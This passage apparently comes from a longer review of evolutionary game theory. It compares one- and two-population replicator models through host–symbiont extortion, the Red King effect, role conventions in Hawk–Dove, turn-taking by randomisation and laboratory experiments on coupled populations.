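Hilbe and colleagues found much more durable extortion in simulations of hosts and symbionts, organisms that live inside them. Each simulation had 40 hosts, each with 20 symbionts, and ran for 2,000 host generations. All the organisms started out cooperating unconditionally, and their memory-one strategies changed through small random mutations.

When hosts and symbionts evolved at the same speed, both sides ended up always defecting. When symbionts evolved 200 times as fast, they first gained by cooperating less, but the hosts then evolved extortion and the symbionts returned to cooperation. In the end, the hosts earned more than 2, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and on average more than ten times as much as the symbionts. These results come from two runs that the researchers describe as typical.

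They say this outcome requires players from different populations that evolve at different speeds. The calculation above meets both conditions, yet extortion still collapses. The simulation adds a third condition by giving each host its own group of symbionts. When a host switches to defection, its symbionts stop cooperating, and they do so within the host's lifetime if they evolve fast enough. If all hosts drew their partners from one pool, the defecting host would keep meeting cooperators.

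Selection among hosts therefore compares what each strategy earns after the symbionts have adapted to it:

| Host's strategy | Share of cooperative moves returned | Host earns | Symbiont earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | none, since symbionts defect | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| Extortion, χ = 2 | 71% | 2.29 | 1.14 |
| Extortion, χ = 10 | 42% | 2.58 | 0.26 |
| Limit as χ grows | 33% | 2.67 | 0 |

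Defection is now the worst strategy for a host, and extortion is better than fairness. Hosts gain by returning less, down to one third, where the symbiont no longer benefits from cooperating.

Frean and Abraham (2004), in *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, found this limit before anyone had described extortion strategies in general. In their model, organisms can cooperate to any degree between 0 and 1, and hosts respond in proportion to what they receive. A symbiont gains by giving more if the host's response to full cooperation exceeds its response to none by more than the ratio of cost to benefit, which is one third in the example above. The best strategy for a slow host, which Frean and Abraham call the miser, is to give nothing to a defector and just over this ratio to a full cooperator.

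The simulation had 100 hosts with 25 symbionts each, and the symbionts went through 25 generations each time a new host replaced an old one. Hosts and symbionts started with random strategies. Misers came to dominate among the hosts, and nearly all symbionts cooperated almost unconditionally. After about 20 host generations, the symbionts' average payoff stayed below a tenth of the hosts'.

Hosts also had to respond to each symbiont individually. When they responded to the average cooperation of all their symbionts, every symbiont in a host got the same return, so those that contributed least had the most offspring. Both sides soon defected.

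The biological motive for the model was that many symbionts seem to gain little from their hosts. For example, most rhizobia, the bacteria that supply legumes with nitrogen, hardly reproduce once inside the root nodules. The model fits this observation but does not establish its cause. Frean and Abraham give reasons to expect less extreme outcomes in nature. Symbionts may be able to leave, and a miserly host may support fewer of them. As a host approaches the miser strategy, its symbionts also gain less from cooperating, so selection on them weakens.

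The physical arrangement can favour hosts in another way. *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* models hosts and symbionts that cannot live without each other. Selection among hosts can force symbionts to cooperate, but symbionts have no similar way to force hosts to cooperate, because competing symbionts in the same host all experience the same host traits.

### The Red King effect

Biologists usually expect fast evolution to be an advantage, which they call the Red Queen effect after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, argue that when two species benefit from each other, the slower one is likely to get the larger share. Hilbe and colleagues describe extortion by hosts as an example, but the original effect is different because it concerns games with two strict equilibria,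 where speed affects which one the populations reach.

The game is a form of Snowdrift in which each species can be generous or selfish:

| Own strategy | against generous | against selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 1.5 | 1 |
| Selfish | 2 | 0 |

Let x and y be the shares of generous players in the two populations, and let r₁ and r₂ be the populations' speeds. The replicator equations are

dx/dt = r₁x(1 − x)(1 − 1.5y)

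dy/dt = r₂y(1 − y)(1 − 1.5x)

The speeds of change, r₁ and r₂, affect only the basins of attraction, not the rest points or their stability. The state in which two thirds of each population is generous is a saddle, and the two states in which one population is selfish and the other generous are strict equilibria. At the equilibrium where the first population is selfish, the eigenvalues are −0.5r₁ and −r₂, which are negative whatever the speeds.

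The effect is clearest when the second population changes so fast that it settles before the first has changed. If fewer than two thirds of the first population are generous, generosity has the higher payoff in the second, which becomes entirely generous. Selfishness then has the higher payoff in the first population, so the slow side gets the better role. If more than two thirds of the first population are generous, the fast side becomes selfish and gets the better role. With uniformly random starts, the slow side therefore gets the better role two thirds of the time. At equal speeds, each side gets it half of the time, and with an eightfold difference in speed the slow side gets it about 60% of the time.

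In a companion chapter with the same main title (2003), Bergstrom and Lachmann compare slow evolution to having one's hands tied in a negotiation. If one population cannot adjust quickly, its partner is left to do the adjusting.

Whether this helps depends on where the populations start. If both are mostly selfish, the fast side becomes generous first. If both are mostly generous, the fast side is the first to exploit the other. Max Planck Society's *Evolving slower gets you the bigger piece of the pie* (2003) gives a reason to expect selfish starts to be more common. Each species grows best in places where it is selfish and its partner is generous, so most individuals of both species may come from mainly selfish groups. When these individuals meet, the slow side has the advantage.

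Which population benefits also depends on the payoffs. In general, if starting points are uniformly random, a very slow population gets the better role with probability equal to the share of generous players at the saddle. In the Hawk–Dove game of Oprea and colleagues, only one third of players at the saddle are doves, so the slow population becomes the hawks from only one third of starts. Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, report the same reversal in Bergstrom and Lachmann's model. The basins favour the slow population if the payoff from mutual generosity is above 1, and the fast one if it is below 1.

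The starting mix can matter a lot, as the scheduling game shows. When δ = 0.95 and only PPA and APA are in use, the generous rule is APA, which opens Away, and its share at the saddle is 11.5%. From uniformly random starts, a very slow population would get the better role only 11.5% of the time. But if households rarely open Away at first, both populations start with a smaller share of APA than at the saddle, and the fast one ends up going Away first.

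### Larger groups, finite populations and real species

Many relationships between species involve more than two individuals. A caterpillar, for example, may feed several ants in exchange for protection. Gokhale and Traulsen (2012), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, extend the game to larger groups in which generous players share the cost and one generous player is enough to produce the benefit. In a group of 20, someone else is likely to contribute, so generosity gives a higher payoff only when it is rare. Increasing the group from two players to 20 moves the saddle from 66.7% generous players to 6.3%.

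With the same eightfold difference in speed, the fast population now gets the better role from most starting points. If the difference were extreme, the slow population would get the better role from only about 6% of starting points.

Even one extra player can reverse the effect if it joins only one side's interactions. Suppose members of the slow population still play in pairs, but each member of the fast population plays with two members of the slow one. The fast side then stops being generous once about 44% of the slow population are generous, instead of 67%, so a very slow population would win only 44% of the time. Gao, Li and Wang (2015) find in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* that rewards and unequal payoffs can also switch which side has the advantage.

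All these results concern which equilibrium the populations reach first. In a finite population, chance can later move them from one equilibrium to the other. Veller and colleagues simulated this, usually with 50 members per population, and found that the advantage often reverses in the long run. In the game above, the slow side tends to do better after 50 generations, but it does worse after many thousands if it is slow because selection acts weakly on it.

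The reversal happens because leaving an equilibrium requires a harmful mutation to spread by chance. When one side is selfish and the other generous, a selfish player who becomes generous loses 0.5, while a generous player who becomes selfish loses 1. The less harmful mutation is more likely to spread, so the populations usually leave the equilibrium because the selfish side becomes generous. This happens more easily if selection on that side is weak. When two generous players earn only 0.5 each, a selfish player who becomes generous loses 1.5, and the generous side usually changes instead, so weak selection is a disadvantage at first and an advantage later.

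The effect of a difference in speed therefore depends on its source. In the long run, when mutations are rare, differences in generation time or mutation rate give neither side an advantage in this game, while differences in population size or the strength of selection do. But the long run may be too distant to matter, since it begins after roughly 1,000 to 10,000 generations for populations of 50, and the time to reach it grows exponentially with population size when selection is strong.

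Veller and colleagues find that faster evolution is an advantage in antagonistic relationships, such as those between hosts and parasites, whatever the cause of the speed. They model a game like matching pennies in finite populations with mutation. This advantage does not appear in the replicator equation, because each population's average payoff over a full loop equals its payoff at the mixed equilibrium, regardless of the speeds.

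Evidence from real species is indirect. Rubin and Moreau (2016), in *Comparative genomics reveals convergent rates of evolution in ant–plant mutualisms*, compared the genomes of three ant species that depend on a partnership with plants and four related species that do not. The genomes of the plant-dependent ants had evolved faster. This counts against the idea that mutualism generally slows evolution, but it does not test whether the slower partner gets more of the benefit. Testing that would require measuring how the ants and their plants divide the gains and how quickly the relevant behaviour evolves in each.

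## When one population is enough

Two populations matter when the two sides of an encounter do different things. But a single population works almost as well if the best stable outcome is symmetric, if players can see who has which role, or if they can let chance decide who goes first.

### When both sides do the same

A strict equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy is asymptotically stable in either model, because newcomers earn less than residents. Russell and colleagues analyse the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with restarts in a single population, which is enough because the game has no asymmetric equilibrium. In this game, partners restart their sequences of moves whenever their moves differ, much as a defector might leave for a new partner who doesn't know what happened before. If they reach the end of a sequence, they repeat its last move forever.

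Stable cooperation has to begin with mutual defection because a defector then goes through these opening rounds again after every restart. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, permanent cooperation yields 3 per round, and a player who always defects in the first cooperative round earns:

| Opening rounds of mutual defection | Defector's repeating payoffs | Average per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5.00 |
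| 1 | 1, 5 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 5 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 5 | 2.00 |

With one round of mutual defection, a very patient player earns as much by defecting as by cooperating, but with two rounds the player earns less by defecting. Cooperating for a while before defecting raises the defector's average, but never quite to 3.

Russell and colleagues prove that two opening defections are also sufficient for stability if players are very patient. Each remaining move can be either cooperation or defection, except the last, which must be cooperation. Among sequences of seven moves, 16 that end in cooperation are stable, and the only other stable sequence is permanent defection.

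The best of the 16 sequences defects only twice, but its basin is smaller than those of sequences with longer openings. In simulations from 100,000 starting mixes, this basin shrank as Russell and colleagues allowed longer sequences, because more rivals could then exploit the best sequence by defecting at some later point. The basin of permanent defection also shrinks. With three moves, their formula limits it to at most a third of all starting mixes, and with seven, to at most an eleventh.

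Accidental restarts make cooperation harder because a pair may have to repeat the opening even though nobody defected. A sequence with two opening defections remains stable only if the chance of an accidental restart is below about 38% per round. Longer openings raise this limit towards 50%.

Two populations would have the same stable states, because two different sequences cannot form an equilibrium. In the round where the sequences first differ, one player cooperates, the other defects, and the cooperator earns 0. The cooperator would do better by defecting in the last earlier round where both cooperated or, if there was no such round, by always defecting.

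The basins can still differ. Suppose very patient players use only permanent defection or the sequence that defects twice and then cooperates. A single population ends in defection from one third of uniformly random starts, compared with about 26% for two populations. The share is lower with two because a large share of cooperators in one population can make up for a small share in the other. The one-population model therefore gives the right outcomes here but not their exact frequencies.

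### Owners and intruders

In Hawk–Dove the good outcomes are asymmetric, but a single population can reach them if the contestants have recognisable roles. Maynard Smith and Parker call a difference between contestants an uncorrelated asymmetry if it affects neither what they stand to gain nor their chances in a fight. They consider contests between the discoverer of a resource and a latecomer. They doubt that any real difference has no effect at all, but if even an irrelevant difference can settle a contest, so can one whose effect is too small to explain by itself why one animal gives way.

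A strategy now has to specify what an animal does in each role. One such rule is to play Hawk as the owner of a territory and Dove as an intruder. Suppose that everyone follows this rule, that each contest is between an owner and an intruder, and that each animal is the owner half of the time. With the Hawk–Dove payoffs of 0, 3, 9 and 15 used earlier, a newcomer can expect:

| Newcomer's rule | as owner | as intruder | Average |
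|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk as owner, Dove as intruder | 15 | 3 | 9 |
| Always Hawk | 15 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Always Dove | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Dove as owner, Hawk as intruder | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |

The owner rule is a strict equilibrium with an average payoff of 9, compared with 5 in a population that ignores roles and is two thirds hawks. The opposite rule, under which owners retreat and intruders take over, is just as stable when everyone follows it.

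The mixed state that ignores roles is no longer evolutionarily stable. Newcomers who follow the owner rule earn 5 against residents, the same as residents earn against each other. But newcomers earn an average of 9 against each other, while residents earn only 7 against newcomers, so the newcomers spread.

If a territory is worth more to its owner than to an intruder, the two role rules are no longer equivalent. Maynard Smith and Parker analyse this case for a contest of endurance, in which the animal that persists longer wins. Both rules can still be stable, but a population that starts out ignoring roles evolves towards the rule that favours the contestant with more to gain.

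### Selten's theorem

In *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (working paper 1978, article 1980), Selten proved the theorem mentioned earlier, that only strict equilibria are evolutionarily stable if the two contestants always have different roles. A stable strategy in a single population with roles must therefore prescribe a definite action in each role.

Geritz (2011) gives a short proof using newcomers who differ from the residents in only one role. For example, residents might mix between Hawk and Dove as intruders, while newcomers always play Hawk as intruders but behave like residents as owners. Two newcomers are never both in that role when they meet, just as two newcomers in the same one of two separate populations never meet, so selection does not remove them.

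The proof fails if two owners can meet, because newcomers with the same role can then affect each other's payoffs. Kôno (2010), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies Based on Bayesian Games*, proves a stronger version of the theorem and analyses a Hawk–Dove game with such encounters.

The theorem also depends on the definition of evolutionary stability. *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (Dubey, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) compares several definitions. Mixed strategies fail if residents have to earn more than newcomers in both roles, or in the two roles combined. To let mixed strategies qualify, other researchers later proposed weaker definitions, which require residents to do better in at least one role.

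Roles that do not affect payoffs work like an outside signal. In a correlated equilibrium, each player acts on such a signal and neither gains by ignoring it. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* shows that the evolutionarily stable outcomes of a game with such roles are exactly the strict and symmetric correlated equilibria of the game without them.

### One population with roles or two populations

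*Evolution in Partnership Games, an Equivalence Result* (Schlag, 1994) distinguishes two ways to model a game with roles. Players can belong to one population and receive a role at random before each game, or each role can have its own population. Selten's result holds in both models, but they differ in who competes with whom.

With one population, an animal's success depends on its payoffs in both roles, so Gaunersdorfer and colleagues track four types, one for each combination of behaviour as owner and as intruder. In the Hawk–Dove example, whichever is more common, the owner rule or its opposite, earns more than the other by 4.5 times the difference between their shares. It therefore keeps gaining on the other, and almost every starting mix of the four types leads to one of these two conventions.

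The one-population equations match those for two separate populations only if behaviour in one role is independent of behaviour in the other. A measure of this is the share of animals that always play Hawk times the share that always play Dove, divided by the product of the shares of the two role rules (Hawk as owner and Dove as intruder, and the reverse). Gaunersdorfer and colleagues show that this ratio never changes under the replicator equation. If it equals 1, the shares of hawks among owners and among intruders change exactly as they would in two populations. In sexual species, reproduction separates the genes for the two roles, which moves the ratio towards 1.

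The ratio doesn't affect which conventions are stable in Hawk–Dove, but it matters in games that cycle. In the Battle of the Sexes, two separate populations circle forever. A single population that carries genes for both sexes' behaviour spirals inward if coyness and philandering tend to occur in the same individuals, and outward if they tend not to. The inward spiral leads to a point on a line of rest points, and chance can move the population along this line until the spiral turns outward.

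Payoffs also differ between the models. In the one-population role game, every animal earns 9 on average because it is sometimes the owner and sometimes the intruder. With two populations, the hawks always earn 15 and the doves always earn 3. The biologist Alan Grafen argues that animals that are always in the losing role will not respect the convention if success in contests is essential for reproduction. With no prospect of owning a territory, they have little to lose, so even a fight with poor odds may be worthwhile, whereas an intruder that may own a territory next week has a reason to avoid injury.

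This is an objection to treating the payoffs as fixed, so it applies to two populations as well. In the matrix above, a permanent intruder still does better by yielding, which earns 3, than by fighting, which earns 0. If never holding a territory means having no offspring, the payoff of 3 for yielding is wrong.

Roles could solve the scheduling problem too. Suppose whenever two households meet, the one with the lower address number opens Away and the other opens at the preferred time. Every pair then takes turns, and the average cost is 0.75, the same as with two populations, compared with 0.97 for the mix of PPA and APA. A label with only two values, such as odd and even, would leave many pairs with the same label and no way to decide which household opens Away. The household with the lowest number always has to open Away, but Grafen's objection has little force here because that household's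 cost is still 0.769 per round instead of 1. Designers of learning agents can similarly give each agent an identifier.

### A recent experiment with fixed roles

Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour*, studied a game in which the roles do affect payoffs. In the Centipede Game, two players alternately choose to take or pass. Taking ends the game and gives the taker 75% of a shared resource, which grows with every pass. Player A chooses at steps 1, 3 and 5, and player B at steps 2, 4 and 6. If nobody takes, each player gets nothing in one version of the experiment and half of the resource in the other. Self-interested players who reason backwards from the end would take at the first step in both versions.

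Few participants played this way. The researchers recruited 326 people online, gave each a fixed role and had them play twice with different partners. According to their statistical model, the chance that nobody took was about 25% in the version with a fair split at the end and below 1% in the version that ended with nothing. In the fair-split version, the share of games that ended at the first step fell from 30% in the first round to 15% in the second.

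To explain the difference, Saponara and colleagues used replicator dynamics with one population for each role. They allowed five rules, each setting a player's chance of taking at each of three turns, and let players put some weight on the partner's payoff. In the version that ended with nothing, both populations settled on taking with probability 25%, then 50%, then 75%. In the version with the fair split, both settled on taking with probability 21% at every turn. The probability that all six decisions are passes is then 0.79⁶, or 24%, close to the rate among participants.

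The two roles therefore ended up with the same rule, although the two-population model did not require it. The fit is weaker evidence about the cause. The researchers estimated the weight on the partner's payoff separately for each version, getting 0.1 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Participants in both versions came from the same pool, so the higher weight may reflect an effect of the fair ending that the model leaves out. Because each person played only two rounds, the experiment tests where the populations settle but provides little evidence about how they get there.

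### Letting chance decide who goes first

Players without roles can create them by randomising. In Bhaskar's *Breaking the Symmetry* (1997), both players follow the same rule and choose at random until their actions differ. From then on, each player's own past action can serve as a label, but they still need a convention for using it. Under a "bourgeois" convention, the player who got the better role keeps it, and under an "egalitarian" one the players swap roles.

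Swapping roles makes players more likely to agree in the first round. Suppose a game lasts two rounds. In each round, the better role is worth 4 and the worse one 1, and both players get nothing if they choose the same action. If the winner of the first round keeps the better role, each player insists on it about 86% of the time, and their first actions differ with probability 24%. If they will swap, both roles are worth 5 in total, so each player insists half of the time and their first actions differ with probability 50%.

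*Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry* (Lau and Mui, 2011) applies this idea to indefinitely repeated games. In its rule, players randomise after any round in which they chose the same action and swap actions after any round in which they differed. A player who refuses to swap therefore sends the pair back to randomising. Lau and Mui show that at most one such rule is an equilibrium, and that in it both players yield with the same probability when they randomise. If yielding is the best reply to an opponent who insists, as in Hawk–Dove, the equilibrium exists for any discount factor. In games like the scheduling game, where insisting is always better in a single round, it exists only if the players are patient enough.

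For the scheduling game with p = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, let a be the probability of going Away while randomising, and let V be the expected cost per round. Once the actions differ, the player who got the preferred time first pays 0.731 on average and the other pays 0.769. If both choose the preferred time, each pays 1 for that round, which has a weight of 0.05, and they randomise again. If both go Away, each pays 2.5 for that round. Players randomise only if both actions have the same expected cost. Staying at the preferred time gives

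V = 0.731a + (1 − a)(0.05 + 0.95V)

and going Away gives

V = 0.769(1 − a) + a(0.125 + 0.95V)

The solution is a ≈ 0.163 and V ≈ 0.786. A single population that uses this rule gets about 86% of the benefit of perfect turn-taking. The rest is lost in the opening rounds, because the two players take 3.7 rounds on average to choose different actions. A planner who could choose the probability of yielding would set it at about 26%, but this would lower V only to 0.781.

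The prospect of randomising again deters players from breaking the pattern later. A player who refuses to go Away when it is their turn loses 1 in that round and then expects to lose 0.786, for a weighted average loss of 0.797, compared with 0.769 for going Away as agreed. Giving up a good turn raises the average loss by more, from 0.731 to 0.872.

The rule also resists newcomers who yield with a different probability. Against residents, they score 0.786, the same as residents do. When newcomers meet each other, those who yield less often stay stuck together at the preferred time for longer, and those who yield more often go Away together more often. In both cases residents do better against the newcomers than the newcomers do among themselves, just as in single-population Hawk–Dove. A wrong move also does less damage under this rule, because it only sends the pair back to randomising. With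 PPA and APA, it ends turn-taking permanently.

Impatience is a more serious limit. For these costs, the equilibrium exists whenever δ is greater than p, the same condition as for turn-taking between PPA and APA. But at δ = 0.6, players yield with probability below 4%, and their actions would take about 14 rounds on average to differ. The game lasts only 2.5 rounds on average, so most pairs never take turns, and the cost is 0.96. With visible roles or two populations, turn-taking starts in the first round, and the cost is 0.75 at any δ above p.

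In *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers find more generally that requiring patient players to use the same strategy hardly restricts the payoffs they can achieve, but does restrict which of these are equilibrium payoffs.

In the simple one-population model of the scheduling game, therefore, nothing distinguishes the two sides. Adding a second population distinguishes them by giving every player a permanent label. Within one population, a visible role also distinguishes them, and players who can randomise and remember their own last move can create the distinction themselves if the game lasts long enough.

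## Experiments with people, and matching within and between groups

The theory predicts that a stable mix of hawks and doves will break up when the players are split into two groups and each player meets only members of the other group, even if the people and the payoffs stay the same. Oprea and colleagues tested this with students at the University of California, Santa Cruz.

### One room, matched in two ways

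The experiment had eight sessions, seven with 12 participants and one with 10. In each session, participants played Hawk–Dove for 20 two-minute periods, with the payoffs of 0, 15, 3 and 9 used earlier. Participants saw the actions labelled A and B and could switch between them at any moment. They earned money continuously, at the average payoff of their current action against all current opponents.

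In ten of the periods, participants earned payoffs against everyone else in the room, and in the other ten, only against people in the other half of the room. Four sessions began with one group and four with two. The instructions mentioned both arrangements, but the researchers never told participants which one was in force, and the screen gave no obvious clue. Because nobody could plan for the change, any difference in behaviour had to come from people reacting to their payoffs.

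The researchers' estimates for the end of a period are:

| | One group, predicted | One group, observed | Two groups, predicted | Two groups, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hawks | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| Gap in Hawk play between the halves | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Efficiency | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |
| Gini coefficient | 0% | 4% | 33% | 28% |

Efficiency is total earnings as a share of the maximum, and the Gini coefficient measures inequality, with 0% meaning that everyone earns the same. The predicted gap in a single group is above zero because each half has only six people. If they all independently play Hawk with probability two thirds, the two halves' rates of Hawk play will differ by 21 percentage points on average, by chance. The observed gap started near this level in both arrangements. It stayed there with one group but grew throughout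 the period with two.

Two groups were clearly more efficient than one, but by the end they were only slightly more efficient than if everyone had chosen actions by coin toss. In this game only encounters between two hawks waste anything, so efficiency equals 100% minus the share of such encounters. Each period started with randomly assigned actions, which made about a quarter of encounters hawk against hawk and put efficiency at 75%. Efficiency then dropped in both arrangements as Hawk play rose, but with two groups it recovered to slightly above 75%.

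### Where convergence fell short

With an average of 58% hawks and a gap of 60 percentage points between the halves, about 88% of the more hawkish half played Hawk, compared with about 28% of the other half. In halves of six people, that is about five people in the first and one or two in the second.

Oprea and colleagues suggest that the dovish half may have strayed more because it had less to gain from choosing the action with the higher payoff. At these shares, members of the hawkish half earn about 3.5 points more from Hawk than from Dove, while members of the dovish half earn only 1.9 points more from Dove than from Hawk. Oprea and colleagues also found that the share of people choosing the higher-payoff action rose to about 80% with two groups but stayed near 60% with a single group, where the payoffs were nearly equal and people had little reason to choose carefully.

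In the first seconds of the two-group periods, Hawk play jumped well above what the payoffs could explain, especially in later periods, and then declined. The researchers suspect vendettas, in which people on the losing side briefly refuse to yield.

They also used the random starting actions to test which half would become the hawks. In 58 periods the halves started with different shares of hawks, and the researchers checked whether each half ended in the same role as in the period before:

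| Starting shares | Periods that ended in the old roles |
|---|---|
| On opposite sides of two thirds, matching the old roles | 17 of 19 |
| On opposite sides of two thirds, reversing the old roles | 9 of 20 |
| On the same side of two thirds, old hawks ahead | 6 of 8 |
| On the same side of two thirds, old hawks behind | 10 of 11 |

The last row contradicts the replicator equation, because the half that started with fewer hawks almost always ended up with more. The wider class of dynamics described earlier fits better because it allows this. But neither model includes memory, and earlier periods evidently influenced the participants' choices.

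In the single group, most people seem to have specialised in one action, which is easier in a small group. With eight hawks among 12 people, each hawk faces seven hawks among 11 opponents and would lose about 0.3 points by switching, while each dove faces eight and would lose about 0.5. The mix is therefore a strict equilibrium among these 12 people, but not in an infinite population. With two groups of six and four hawks in each, nobody loses by switching.

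### Earlier experiments in separate rounds

Before this study, participants usually chose simultaneously in a limited number of rounds, and the split was much harder to find. Oprea and colleagues cite experiments, published by Daniel Friedman in 1996, in which participants played 10 to 16 rounds of each game. In two-population Hawk–Dove, play stayed within two players of the mixed state in 81% of cases and came within one player of a pure equilibrium in only 14%.

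Bouchez and Friedman (2000) summarise these and related experiments in *Equilibrium Convergence in Normal Form Games*. They think many runs that seemed to have settled at an unstable mixed equilibrium were slowly moving away from it. This is plausible because the replicator equation also predicts a slow start near a saddle, where players gain almost nothing by switching. Convergence was faster when participants met every possible opponent in each round, rather than one at random, and when they could see past choices. In groups smaller than six, people were more willing to give up some of their payoff to help the group, a behaviour that evolutionary models of this kind leave out.

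Van Huyck, Battalio and colleagues (1995), in *On the Origin of Convention*, had found stronger evidence in a bargaining game with more rounds. Two people each propose a division of a dollar, and in cents the payoffs are:

| Own proposal | other asks for 60 | other asks for 50 | other asks for 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 for oneself | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 50 for oneself | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 40 for oneself | 40 | 0 | 0 |

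An equal split and a 60–40 split in either direction are all strict equilibria. Asking for 60 is attractive at first because it guarantees at least 30. If nobody asks for 50, the remaining game works like Hawk–Dove. A single population then settles with six sevenths of players asking for 60 and an average payoff of 34 cents. Two populations can settle with one asking for 60 and the other for 40.

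In all four sessions with one group of eight people, the equal split disappeared and play stayed near the mix, although too few people asked for 60. Of the eight sessions with two groups of seven, five ended with one group getting 60 and the other 40. In each of these five, the replicator equation correctly predicted from the opening rounds which group would get 60, though one session took more than 45 rounds to reach that split. The other three sessions showed no lasting difference between the groups.

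The starting mix of demands mattered as much as the matching. When Van Huyck and colleagues removed the guaranteed 30 cents, most people asked for 50 from the beginning. Two groups then settled on the equal split in both sessions, although the unequal splits were still strict equilibria.

### When people meet both groups

Most real groups are neither fully mixed nor fully separate. Traders in a village, for example, bargain with their neighbours and also with visitors. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, connect the two models with a coupling parameter, κ, the fraction of a player's payoff that comes from meetings with the other population. With V for the value of the territory and C for the cost of a fight, their equations are

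ds₁/dt = s₁(1 − s₁) × ½[V − C((1 − κ)s₁ + κs₂)]

ds₂/dt = s₂(1 − s₂) × ½[V − C((1 − κ)s₂ + κs₁)]

The expression in the inner brackets is the share of hawks among a player's opponents. At κ = 1 the equations describe two populations that meet only each other. At κ = 0 they describe two isolated populations, each of which settles on its own mix.

The model assumes that players use the same action against everyone. They may not be able to tell which group an opponent belongs to, or they may want a reputation that holds everywhere. A company's pay scheme, for instance, stays the same whoever it deals with. If players could tell the groups apart and act differently towards each, encounters within and between groups would be separate games, and κ would not matter.

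With the payoffs used in both experiments, V is 12 and C is 18, so Hawk's advantage is 6 minus 9 times the share of hawks among the opponents. Near the mixed state, where both populations have two thirds hawks, small disturbances follow

dε₁/dt ≈ −2[(1 − κ)ε₁ + κε₂]

dε₂/dt ≈ −2[(1 − κ)ε₂ + κε₁]

Equal disturbances shrink at rate 2 for any κ. If the disturbances are opposite (ε₂ = −ε₁), the first equation becomes dε₁/dt ≈ (4κ − 2)ε₁, so a small gap between the populations closes if κ is below 1/2 and widens if it is above. An extra hawk makes Hawk less attractive in both populations, and the gap widens when this effect is stronger in the other population than in the hawk's own.

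The threshold of 1/2 does not depend on V and C. In the general derivation for symmetric games, L turns a deviation among the opponents into a rate of change. Coupling leaves L unchanged for the part of a disturbance that the two populations share, and multiplies it by 1 − 2κ for the part that is opposite in the two. So if a mix attracts a single population and all the eigenvalues of L are negative real numbers, two coupled populations always leave the mix once κ exceeds 1/2.

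Two equally large groups that mix at random have κ = 1/2, because half of everyone's encounters are with the other group. Hawk's advantage is then the same in both groups and depends only on the total number of hawks, so a gap between the groups' shares of hawks neither grows nor closes. The two halves of the room mixed this way in the one-group periods of Oprea and colleagues, which explains why the chance gap of about 21 points persisted. Hawks and doves can separate only if the groups meet each other more often than they would under random mixing.

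### From a partial split to a full one

Just above κ = 1/2 the groups separate, but not completely. If the first population were all hawks and the second all doves, a share 1 − κ of the first population's opponents would be hawks, and a share κ of the second's. Hawk is the better choice when fewer than V/C of the opponents are hawks. Members of the first population therefore stay with Hawk if 1 − κ is below V/C, and members of the second stay with Dove if κ is above V/C. Both conditions hold when

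κ > max(V/C, 1 − V/C)

For V = 12 and C = 18, the threshold for a full split is 2/3 of encounters being between the populations. If V is half of C, the threshold is 1/2, and the populations move directly from the mix to a full split. If V is close to 0 or close to C, a full split needs nearly all encounters to be between the populations.

Between 1/2 and 2/3, the first population is all hawks but the second still contains some. Its members must earn the same from both actions, so two thirds of their opponents must be hawks:

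κ + (1 − κ)s₂ = 2/3

At κ = 0.6 this gives s₂ = 1/6. As κ falls to 1/2, s₂ rises to 1/3. The gap between the populations therefore jumps from 0 to 67 points when κ passes 1/2, and then grows to 100 points at κ = 2/3. (If V is less than half of C, the pure population in this middle range consists of doves.)

### Six levels of mixing in the laboratory

Benndorf and colleagues tested six values of κ on 144 people in Düsseldorf. Each of the six sessions had 24 participants, who played all six values in an order that varied between sessions. For each value, the researchers divided the room at random into two groups of 12, assigned the first actions at random and let people play for 210 seconds. The screen showed one payoff table for meetings within the group and one for meetings with the other group, with the entries already multiplied by 1 − κ and κ respectively. At the end, a die roll determined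 which of the six parts counted for payment.

The results for the last 60 seconds were:

| κ | Predicted hawks in the two groups | Growth rate of a small gap | Predicted gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% and 67% | −2.0 | 0 points | 0 to 13 points |
| 0.2 | 67% and 67% | −1.2 | 0 points | 0 to 13 points |
| 0.4 | 67% and 67% | −0.4 | 0 points | 0 to 13 points |
| 0.6 | 100% and 17% | +0.4 | 83 points | 29 points on average |
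| 0.8 | 100% and 0% | +1.2 | 100 points | 70 to 95 points in five sessions, 45 in one |
| 1 | 100% and 0% | +2.0 | 100 points | 93 points on average |

As predicted, the gap was larger at 0.6 than at 0.4, and larger at 0.8 than at 0.6, in every session the test could use. Both comparisons gave a p-value of 0.031, the lowest this kind of test can produce with only six sessions.

The results were furthest from the prediction at κ = 0.6. Three sessions showed some separation, with gaps of 31, 37 and 65 points, and the other three looked much like the sessions at lower κ. This may partly be because a small gap grows only a fifth as fast at κ = 0.6 as at κ = 1, so 210 seconds may not have been long enough for it to widen.

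As in the Californian experiment, most of the remaining deviations came from the dovish group. At κ = 1, at least 96% of the hawkish group played Hawk in every session, but in several sessions nearly 20% of the dovish group did too. Benndorf and colleagues think some of these people were trying to break the pattern and win the better role for their group. At κ = 0.8, the groups swapped roles several times in some sessions.

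The 93-point gap at κ = 1 is much larger than the 60-point gap that Oprea and colleagues found. The payoffs were the same, but the groups were twice as large, the periods lasted 90 seconds longer and the screens differed, so it's not clear which of these differences mattered.

### Noise as an explanation

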